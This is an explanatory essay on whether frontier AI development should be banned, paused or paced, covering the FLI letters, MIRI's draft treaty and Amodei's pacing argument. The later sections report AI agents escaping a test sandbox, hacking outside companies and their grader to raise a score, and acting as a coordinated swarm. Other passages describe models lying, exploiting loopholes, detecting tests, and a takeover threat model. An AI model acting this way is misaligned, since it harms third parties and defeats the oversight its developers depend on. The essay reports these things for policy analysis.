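# Should AI Development Wait Until It Is Safe? Arguments for Halting, Pacing and Continuing, and for and against Replacement by Machines

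## The three questions and the terms they use

Several companies are openly trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can match or exceed people at nearly all mental work. The debate over whether to wait until such systems are safe involves three questions. Should developers build them only once there is good reason to think them safe? If cautious developers held back, would others build them anyway? And would it be acceptable for machines to gradually replace humanity? Answering one question does not settle the other two, though people often argue as if it did.

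Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the companies that train them. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), OpenAI, Meta and regulators used the phrase to set apart the largest and potentially riskiest models. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that alarmed many people in March 2023, would not count as frontier AI today. Compute is the chips and computing time used to train and run models. Compute matters to policy because outsiders can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence.

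Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks, which would include persuasion and political strategy as well as mathematics and code.

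Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and a misaligned system is one that pursues other goals. Loss of control means that people permanently lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Loss of control and existential catastrophe overlap but are not the same. A terrorist might use an obedient AI and an engineered virus to kill everyone without any loss of control. People might also lose control permanently and live on in comfort, and whether that would be a collapse in humanity's prospects is a large part of the question about replacement.

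### How the answers combine

Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard for an international deal. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed bent on racing to superintelligence, Lifland would restart development, as slowly as the United States could manage without losing to China. With the same fears about AI, Lifland would therefore halt or build depending on what China does.

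That post argues against Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the question is how to build AI and not just whether to. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. If every rival agreed to stop, the first reason would no longer apply, but the other two would. Lifland would then be content to wait until people knew with high confidence how to build AI safely.

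People who agree about replacement may still disagree about whether AI development should halt, slow or continue. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect that humanity's "artificial progeny" would displace it. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a New Atlantis essay hostile to Moravec's school, separates two claims that members of the school tend to treat as one: that replacement is coming whatever anyone does, and that it would be good. A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone might expect machines to displace us and grieve over it. Someone else might welcome worthy successors and still want builders to wait, since a badly made successor could be worth nothing.

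A government's decision to keep building AI can depend on whether it expects others to stop if it does. Suppose, using invented figures, that it values a worldwide halt at 100, a race in which its own careful companies stay in front at 60, and a race it has dropped out of at 40. If it stops and the chance that the others follow is *q*, the expected value is 100*q* + 40(1 − *q*), which exceeds 60 only when *q* is above one third. Two officials who agree on all three values will still disagree about stopping if one puts *q* at a tenth and the other at a half.

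Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the company held that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation that was needed, and that a credible slowdown required several leading labs in several countries, each able to check on the others. In effect, Anthropic was arguing that *q* is low for anyone who stops alone. Lifland would reply that *q* can change, since pausing first is partly meant to show China that the United States is serious.

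### Three forms of the condition

Most people in this debate think AI should be built only under some condition, and hardly anyone favours building it no matter what or never building it. The condition takes three main forms. When the evidence is clear, all three lead to much the same decision, to go ahead with a safe system and hold back a dangerous one. They lead to different decisions when evidence is missing, and some is always missing for a model more capable than any before it.

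| Form of the condition | What to do when evidence is missing | Who carries the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| "Not until shown safe" | Do not build | The builder |
| "Continue unless shown dangerous" | Keep building | Whoever objects |
| "If a threshold is crossed, then slow down" | Depends on whether "we cannot rule it out" counts as crossing | The builder if it does, the objector if it does not |

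The best-known statement of "not until shown safe" is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. The letter calls for powerful AI systems to be developed "only once we are confident" that their effects will be good and their risks manageable, and for safety protocols that make them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts use that standard to protect the accused, but the letter uses it to require developers to prove their systems safe.

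Who must prove safety is a separate question from how much proof is required. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban with conditions for lifting it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and asks for a risk that is very low, though not zero. A rule that demanded literal proof would in effect be a permanent ban. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose objections Mowshowitz reports, could not see how existing research would proceed in practice under "until proven safe". This is a difficulty wherever the evidence for safety has to come from building and testing the kind of system that the rule forbids.

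When nobody has written a rule, a developer follows "continue unless shown dangerous" by default. Amodei's remark that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible follows this rule, although Amodei also wants governments to have the power to block dangerous training and releases. A company that runs fewer tests will find fewer dangers, so the rule gives companies a reason to test less unless someone else compels the tests. "Not until shown safe" has the opposite fault, because an opponent can always ask for one more test.

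OpenAI's preparedness framework is a threshold rule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its new model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level the framework labels "critical". OpenAI thus treated uncertainty as if the threshold had been crossed and took on the burden of proof. An if-then rule does not by itself require this, and another company with the same wording could have continued until a test came back positive. A developer that writes its own thresholds can also revise them, and OpenAI said at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. Days earlier, Anthropic had declared that its most capable models needed no pause so long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. That condition depends on the quality of the safeguards, and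 high capability alone does not call for slowing down.

### Ban, pause and pacing

A ban is a prohibition with no end date. A conditional ban ends when its conditions are met, however long that takes. A pause is a temporary stop to improving frontier AI. Pacing means slowing the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Axios quoted Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describing pacing as labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, rather than as a fixed delay.

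In practice these overlap. A pause that nobody may end until safety protocols exist is a conditional ban. A company that stops one large training run and carries on with everything else has paused that run, but its overall progress may only have slowed. It helps to ask of any proposal what stops, who has to stop it, and what would start it again. A ban can disrupt development less than a pause. Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that a ban on superintelligence would barely affect AI development for some years if the sceptics were right that superintelligence was far off. A pause on everything beyond GPT-4 would have stopped the leading labs' next models at once.

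### From Butler to the pause letter

Samuel Butler, later the author of the novel *Erewhon*, raised all three questions in June 1863 in a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", appears in his *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler wrote that we are creating our own successors, and that they will probably treat us about as well as we treat horses and dogs, because they will need us to feed and repair them. He nonetheless ended by calling for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. If this is impossible, he argued, our servitude has already begun. It is hard to know how serious Butler was. In 1865 the same newspaper printed a second piece in which he rejected his earlier view and described machines as extra limbs of the human body.

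Computers made the subject less fanciful. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records that Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, explained how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities would design better machines than we can. Those would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

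Later writers often drop that proviso, as James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. They also drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good was writing during the Cold War and thought humanity needed the machine's help. By 1998, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Barrat found these later views in biographical notes among papers kept by Good's assistant.

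Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, still thought prevention possible. Writing in Wired (2000) about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, Joy rejected both defensive shields and escape into space, and concluded: "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment". Joy meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which rested on the reasoning that they were hard to create but would then be easy for others to copy. Joy admitted that the new technologies would be harder to police, because their military and commercial uses are hard to separate and inspectors would have to intrude on privacy and trade secrets on an unprecedented scale. According to the introduction to Kurzweil (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied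 that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist, expected the disagreement to end in war. His 2005 book *The Artilect War*, and a later paper with the same title, divide humanity into Cosmists, who would build godlike machines, Terrans, who would forbid them, and Cyborgs, who hope to become such machines themselves. The Cosmists argue that the project is grand and that nobody could halt the economic and military momentum behind it. The Terrans fear extermination and object that the Cosmists are risking other people's lives as well as their own. When de Garis asked lecture audiences to vote on whether to build the machines, they split between 60/40 and 40/60. He admitted he was just as torn, while he was directing a project in China to build an artificial brain.

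The Future of Life Institute's letter brought the argument to a wide public on 22 March 2023. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules.

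The letter did not bring about a pause. Six months later Axios reported that AI development was continuing rapidly, but credited the letter with making fear of AI respectable. By then voters were telling pollsters they were worried, the White House had obtained safety commitments from technology executives, and Britain was preparing an international summit. It is uncertain how much of this the letter caused, since the public was also encountering capable chatbots for the first time. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, was by then talking about "slowing down". Reid Hoffman, cofounder of the AI company Inflection, thought the signatories had thrown away their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

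The AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell also criticised the letter, arguing that it neglected present misuse in favour of hypothetical future threats, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign the letter, but that May both signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war and asked for no particular policy. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He says studying the alignment of those early models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

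In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, after AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had attacked or entered outside systems during tests. These partial stops by individual companies fell far short of the common halt proposed in 2023.

### Where capability stands

By December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the major AI companies, four years after models could barely write a coherent line of it, as Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. At Anthropic, the share had passed 80% by June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, brought large gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. Progress has sped up sharply since about the middle of the year, which Amodei attributes mainly to AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI. Models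 cannot yet design and train their successors without human involvement, though Amodei thinks they may be able to soon. They can already do serious damage without being told to. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

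## The case for a ban until safety is shown

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do this safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. Unlike the six-month pause called for in the institute's earlier letter, the proposed ban has no fixed end date, and it targets a kind of system that nobody has yet built.

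### The two conditions

In March 2026 unions, religious bodies and campaign groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats both of the Statement's conditions with small changes in wording that affect their meaning. In the text printed in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, the ban lasts until there is consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely", which a proven method would satisfy. The Statement's wording is "will be done", so scientists would also have to trust developers to use the method. The Statement's "not lifted before" also makes the two conditions a minimum, whereas the Declaration's "until" suggests that the ban ends once they are met.

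"Safely" and "controllably" are also different requirements. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would be controllable but could help its owner seize power, while a benevolent one might be impossible to correct if it was wrong about something.

The Statement asks for public consent as well as scientific agreement. Its preamble lists economic obsolescence, lost freedom and lost dignity among the dangers, along with extinction. A superintelligence that worked exactly as designed could cause the first three, and computer scientists have no special standing to accept those risks on everyone's behalf. Public approval alone would not be enough, because companies can cultivate it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, remembers hearing colleagues there say that they needed to sell the public on AGI or people would not let them build it.

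Nobody has defined "broad" or "strong", and the signatories have different standards. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", according to the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Mowshowitz would accept a very low risk. A ban that used Bengio's standard would last much longer. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defends the vagueness by arguing that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Dean Ball replies that child labour rules are far easier to implement.

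The ban would not cover what its supporters call AI tools, meaning controllable systems for particular problems in health, energy or education. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz reads it as covering any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. The ban is narrow as written, but the leading models are general systems, and training that makes them better at medicine also improves their other abilities. Anyone turning the Statement into law would have to decide at what point training a general model becomes too dangerous.

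### Why the builder should carry the burden

Governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, have made the fullest attempt to write such a law. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) begin *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* with the problem of irreversibility. They think humanity could probably survive AI-driven unemployment, war, engineered pandemics and police states, terrible as these would be. But if AI systems permanently disempowered people, nobody could correct the mistake.

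Most safety rules come from accidents, and that method fails if people cannot recover from the first accident of a certain kind. Ball, a former White House staffer, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within twenty years, but that government in a democracy is meant to be reactive. His approach works if smaller disasters come first and resemble the big one closely enough to teach people how to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems too capable for people to recover from a failure. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

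The next step in the argument is that present methods cannot rule out the disaster. An automated training process shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can read the system's goals from the weights or set those goals by hand. Scher and colleagues point to failures on easier problems. Users can still craft "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent. Models also lie to users and exploit loopholes to score well on tasks, despite their developers' best efforts.

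These failures show that training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. They do not show that a more capable system would try to take power, but the case for a ban may not need that, since it claims only that nobody can exclude catastrophe. Nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing does not remove the doubt, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

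Supporters conclude from these two steps that the builder must carry the burden of proof. If people wait and the danger turns out to be imaginary, they can start building the following year, but they cannot go back if they build and the danger is real. When one mistake is much easier to repair than the other, doubt should count against the action that risks the worse one. The argument's weakness is that waiting also does irreversible harm, because people will die of diseases that AI might have cured. Those who want to build soon rest their case on this harm.

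Supporters also want the rule to apply to development, since a check before release may come too late. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because the model could carry out cyberattacks. By then the model already existed. A superintelligence might do harm before it is released, and once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who could run a copy as well as everyone who could train one.

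### Near certainty, or one chance in ten

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Nate Soares, its president, hold the stronger version of the argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding, would kill everyone. In their account, training rewards behaviour but does not install a chosen goal, so the system ends up with a goal only loosely related to the one its makers intended. For almost any such goal, people would either be an obstacle or occupy resources the system could use. It might kill people deliberately to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of something else it was doing. Developers would have to get the system's goal right on the first real attempt.

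A conclusion this confident needs every step to be nearly certain. If there are four steps and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. That is horrifying, but it is far from certain that everyone dies. A defender can reply that there are many routes to a bad outcome, so we would not be safe just because one step failed.

The stronger version changes the politics because nobody wins the race. In the earlier invented example, a government valued staying ahead in a race at 60 and dropping out at 40, and stopped only if others were likely enough to follow. If finishing the race kills everyone, both values fall to roughly zero, and stopping makes sense if there is any chance that others will follow.

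Scher and colleagues share much of this pessimism, but they base their proposal on a weaker claim, that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. With about eight billion people alive, that means 800 million expected deaths. They note that societies already take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A one in 5,000 chance of an accident that kills a few thousand people would be roughly that kind of risk.

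Estimates such as the 10 percent figure are personal judgments, with no agreed model behind them. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at the top AI conferences, 38 percent put at least a 10 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The rest gave a lower figure or none. Dario Amodei has said 10 to 25 percent, but for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation, which need not mean extinction.

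The weaker version also assumes that waiting makes the eventual attempt safer. If the risk is 10 percent now and would still be 10 percent after a twenty-year halt, the halt only postpones the danger. If the risk would fall to 2 percent, the halt saves 640 million lives in expectation, which must be weighed against the harm done by the delay. The weaker version therefore depends on how quickly safety research can advance while capabilities stand still. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, think almost any wait is worth it.

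### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues also presented the main text of their proposal at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They admit that the political will for it does not yet exist. The full version contains fifteen treaty articles with commentary and defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because inspectors cannot test for that ability in advance, the treaty counts unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

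The main limit is on the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The table converts the limits into running time on sixteen H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

| Size of training run | Rule under the draft | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
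| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions | More than two years |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

These limits are low enough that training DeepSeek's V3 model again would be illegal. The Chinese company used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations. The treaty would still prohibit far more than the Statement does on Mowshowitz's reading. Scher and colleagues accept this breadth because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

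To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility, though its owner could retain it and keep running permitted models. On the first day, authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips, which are hard to hide because of their size and power use. They would reach clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100. The treaty text gives states 120 days to register everything, but the accompanying timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters, which seems more realistic. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

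The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council. Each would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learned. Member states would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A state suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but the council must approve such inspections by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of their own territory, so checking the two countries that matter most would depend mainly on spies and whistleblowers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the provision is modelled, a state has no right to refuse an inspection, although no government has ever demanded one under that rule.

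The draft treaty allows sanctions against violators first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that never joined. Whether states would sign or obey such a treaty is a large, separate question.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They sketch six stages as one possible path:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
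2. The two governments exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. The world works on alignment, misuse, unemployment and concentrated power.
6. Superintelligence is built, using the solutions found.

Their plan does not stop training until the fourth stage, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that each year of delay spreads more chips around the world and makes monitoring harder.

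One of the draft's assumptions has already weakened. Scher and colleagues judged that the models that existed in August 2025 were probably not capable enough to advance AI research much by themselves, so policing training was mostly enough. AI now does a growing part of the work of building its successors. By their reasoning, inspectors would now also need to monitor what running models are working on, which is harder and more intrusive. In a 2026 paper, Scher accepts that AI may be doing most of the research by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any human researchers, so fewer people could inform on it.

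### Whether a conditional ban could ever end

One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. If none has, "until it is safe" effectively means "never". Ball said that the condition troubled him and that he would have stayed silent about a plain "never". Kokotajlo had assumed that people like Ball would welcome the condition as a compromise.

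Russell's defence of the Statement suggests one answer to that reader, which is that superintelligence can reasonably face a test the telephone did not, because its own developers say it has a significant chance of causing human extinction. A defender of the draft treaty can add that research need not stop, because scientists could study existing models and apply for exceptions to run safety evaluations. But studying today's models may not show whether a much more capable one would be safe. Every position in this debate faces the problem of how to show that, and it is most acute for people who would ban building such a model until it is shown to be safe.

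The objection applies more strongly to the draft treaty than to the Statement. The treaty has no end date. Its commentary suggests conditions for lifting the ban, including a years-long record of success in alignment research, expert consensus, strong controls on misuse and a single monitored global project, but the treaty articles contain none of them. Permanently raising the limits requires the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could prolong the ban for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because it was behind in AI. A country may leave after twelve months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains a legitimate target if it then tries to build AI that the treaty bans.

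Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how eight arms control and environmental treaties end. None defined a success condition that would end the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly covered dissatisfied members who wanted to leave. Finke also expects companies to engineer their way around any condition for lifting a ban, and other groups to try to keep the ban after it has served its purpose.

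Finke's remedy is to limit the treaty to five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Individual members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Members could ask the experts to judge whether particular problems had been solved, much as mathematicians judge solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems, so the experts would not have to put a single number on the chance of extinction.

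An expiry date keeps the ban from becoming permanent, but a government eager to build could reject every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to run out. Development would then resume with nothing shown to be safe. A ban therefore risks either outlasting the danger or ending before the danger has passed, and it is hard to see how any drafting could remove both risks. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares should prefer the risk of a ban that lasts too long, while someone who puts the danger at 10 percent and expects great benefits from AI has good reason to want an expiry date.

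Scher and colleagues agree that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be enough. Some people hope that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves and shorten the wait. Skeptics reply that early systems may not be capable enough, that more capable ones would bring back the danger, and that people would have to trust the systems' answers before they knew how to tell whether the systems were trustworthy.

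### How far the limits on research reach

The draft treaty would ban research as well as training. States would have to prohibit work that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored facilities. They would also have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited work. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal, but the technical body could revise what is banned as circumstances changed.

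Scher and colleagues call restricting research controversial and "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on computation alone would not hold. Better methods have been cutting the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year, which compounds to a factor of 243 over five years. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the threshold for needing permission, and sixteen H100s could train it in three days. The limit would therefore become less effective every year, until inspectors had to monitor home computers. Sudden advances would weaken it faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of ordinary progress on its own.

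A long halt needs limits on research, but it is less clear whether those limits could work. Scher (2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the new methods in two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s, which is half the size of the smallest cluster the draft treaty would monitor. Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster in the world and regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. Of the paper's 28 verification methods, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look most useful against hidden projects. Making the research a crime would also deter most people, and Scher guesses informally that research effort would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level.

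Some of the other methods on the list are unpleasant, including lie detectors, sting operations, monitoring software on researchers' computers and review of papers before publication. Scher admits that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. There are precedents. For example, American law has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them since 1946, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

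### Stagnation and concentrated power

Ball also objected that enforcing the Statement would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. The writer Scott Alexander replied by asking why that would be worse than doing nothing. Scher and colleagues say doing nothing is more authoritarian, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made.

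MIRI's researchers had been more cautious six months earlier. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated four possible futures on four dangers. They rated a global halt low on loss of control, misuse and war, but medium on "bad lock-in", meaning a harmful order that nobody can later undo, such as a worldwide dictatorship. They also rated the status quo, private companies under light regulation, medium on lock-in. By their ratings, a halt is no safer than the status quo on the danger that worries Ball. They can still prefer a halt because they do not expect the status quo to last. They think governments will take more control as AI becomes militarily important, and they rate an American national project high on lock-in, war and loss of control.

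The draft treaty divides power between two governments, each with a veto, which makes a single world dictator less likely. But these two governments, which already dominate the field, would also decide when the rest of the world could proceed with AI development. Other members could recommend changes at a review conference every three years, which the council could ignore. Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not buy AI chips.

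Supporters of the treaty concede that it would slow the benefits of AI. The council could limit chip production to replacements and modest growth, and general models would stay roughly as capable as they were when the treaty took effect. A halt begun now would freeze them at a much more capable level than one begun in 2025, so people would keep the benefits gained since then. But the models left running would also be more dangerous, and more useful to anyone trying to violate the treaty.

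## The case for continuing at a pace safety work can match

Dario Amodei shares several of the fears behind the draft treaty, including that people will lose control of AI systems, but he wants developers to keep building at a slower pace. He thinks the 2023 letter came too early, because that year's models could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking, so safety researchers had little misbehaviour to study. Today's models can do all of these things, which makes them more dangerous but also far more useful to study. Amodei thinks that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong.

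If he is right, halting too early wastes time that would be worth more later. That argument is stronger for laboratory research than for politics. Treaties, inspection methods and expert government agencies take years to build, and work on them can start before a dangerous model exists. Three years after the letter, employees of the leading AI companies were complaining that the world still had no tools for slowing AI down, though some of the time since 2023 could have been spent building them.

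### What changed in 2026

One of Amodei's two reasons for now wanting to slow down is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement.

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution probably explains most of the speedup, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that finding.

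If safety research had not sped up, each year of it would now have to deal with as much AI progress as used to take two years. But AI can speed up safety research too. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar number of days. OpenAI's Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but not quickly enough to keep up with the fastest possible progress in capability.

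Other evidence of acceleration is weaker. IFP points out that, as of August, the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up in its own benchmarks. Those who think the acceleration is real reply that it shows up clearly only when unreleased models are included. IFP also thinks that fully automating AI research might only keep progress on its current trend, if data ran short or if skill at problems with checkable answers did not carry over to messier work.

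Amodei's other reason is the July break-out by OpenAI's agents, whose targets included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the agents' behaviour alarmed Amodei. They worked as a group, and some sacrificed themselves so that others could succeed. They also attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

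That forecast combines one incident with a guess about the rate of progress. The incident is good evidence that agents will break rules to raise a score, but weaker evidence that they would seek power for its own sake. Supporters of a ban can also cite it, since it confirms that developers cannot reliably set a system's goals. Amodei says that researchers can now study failures like this, and that less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

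### Why slow down and not stop

In November, Amodei explained why he still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison with rolling dice, where the odds are fixed, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Well-built AI would also be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, and a halt would give up that defence.

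Amodei also believes that a careful company can improve its rivals. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It works best for the company in the lead, but he concedes that being in the lead also accelerates the whole field. He claims that total risk is still lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. This is hard to test because nobody can observe how the other companies would have behaved without Anthropic.

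Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, which would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states. Mowshowitz also finds that Amodei does not explain why he believes developers can build AI safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it was wrong. So although Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed in safe AI, he gives no test for deciding that. The people who would make that judgment run a company that would lose a great deal by stopping.

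### The employees' letter

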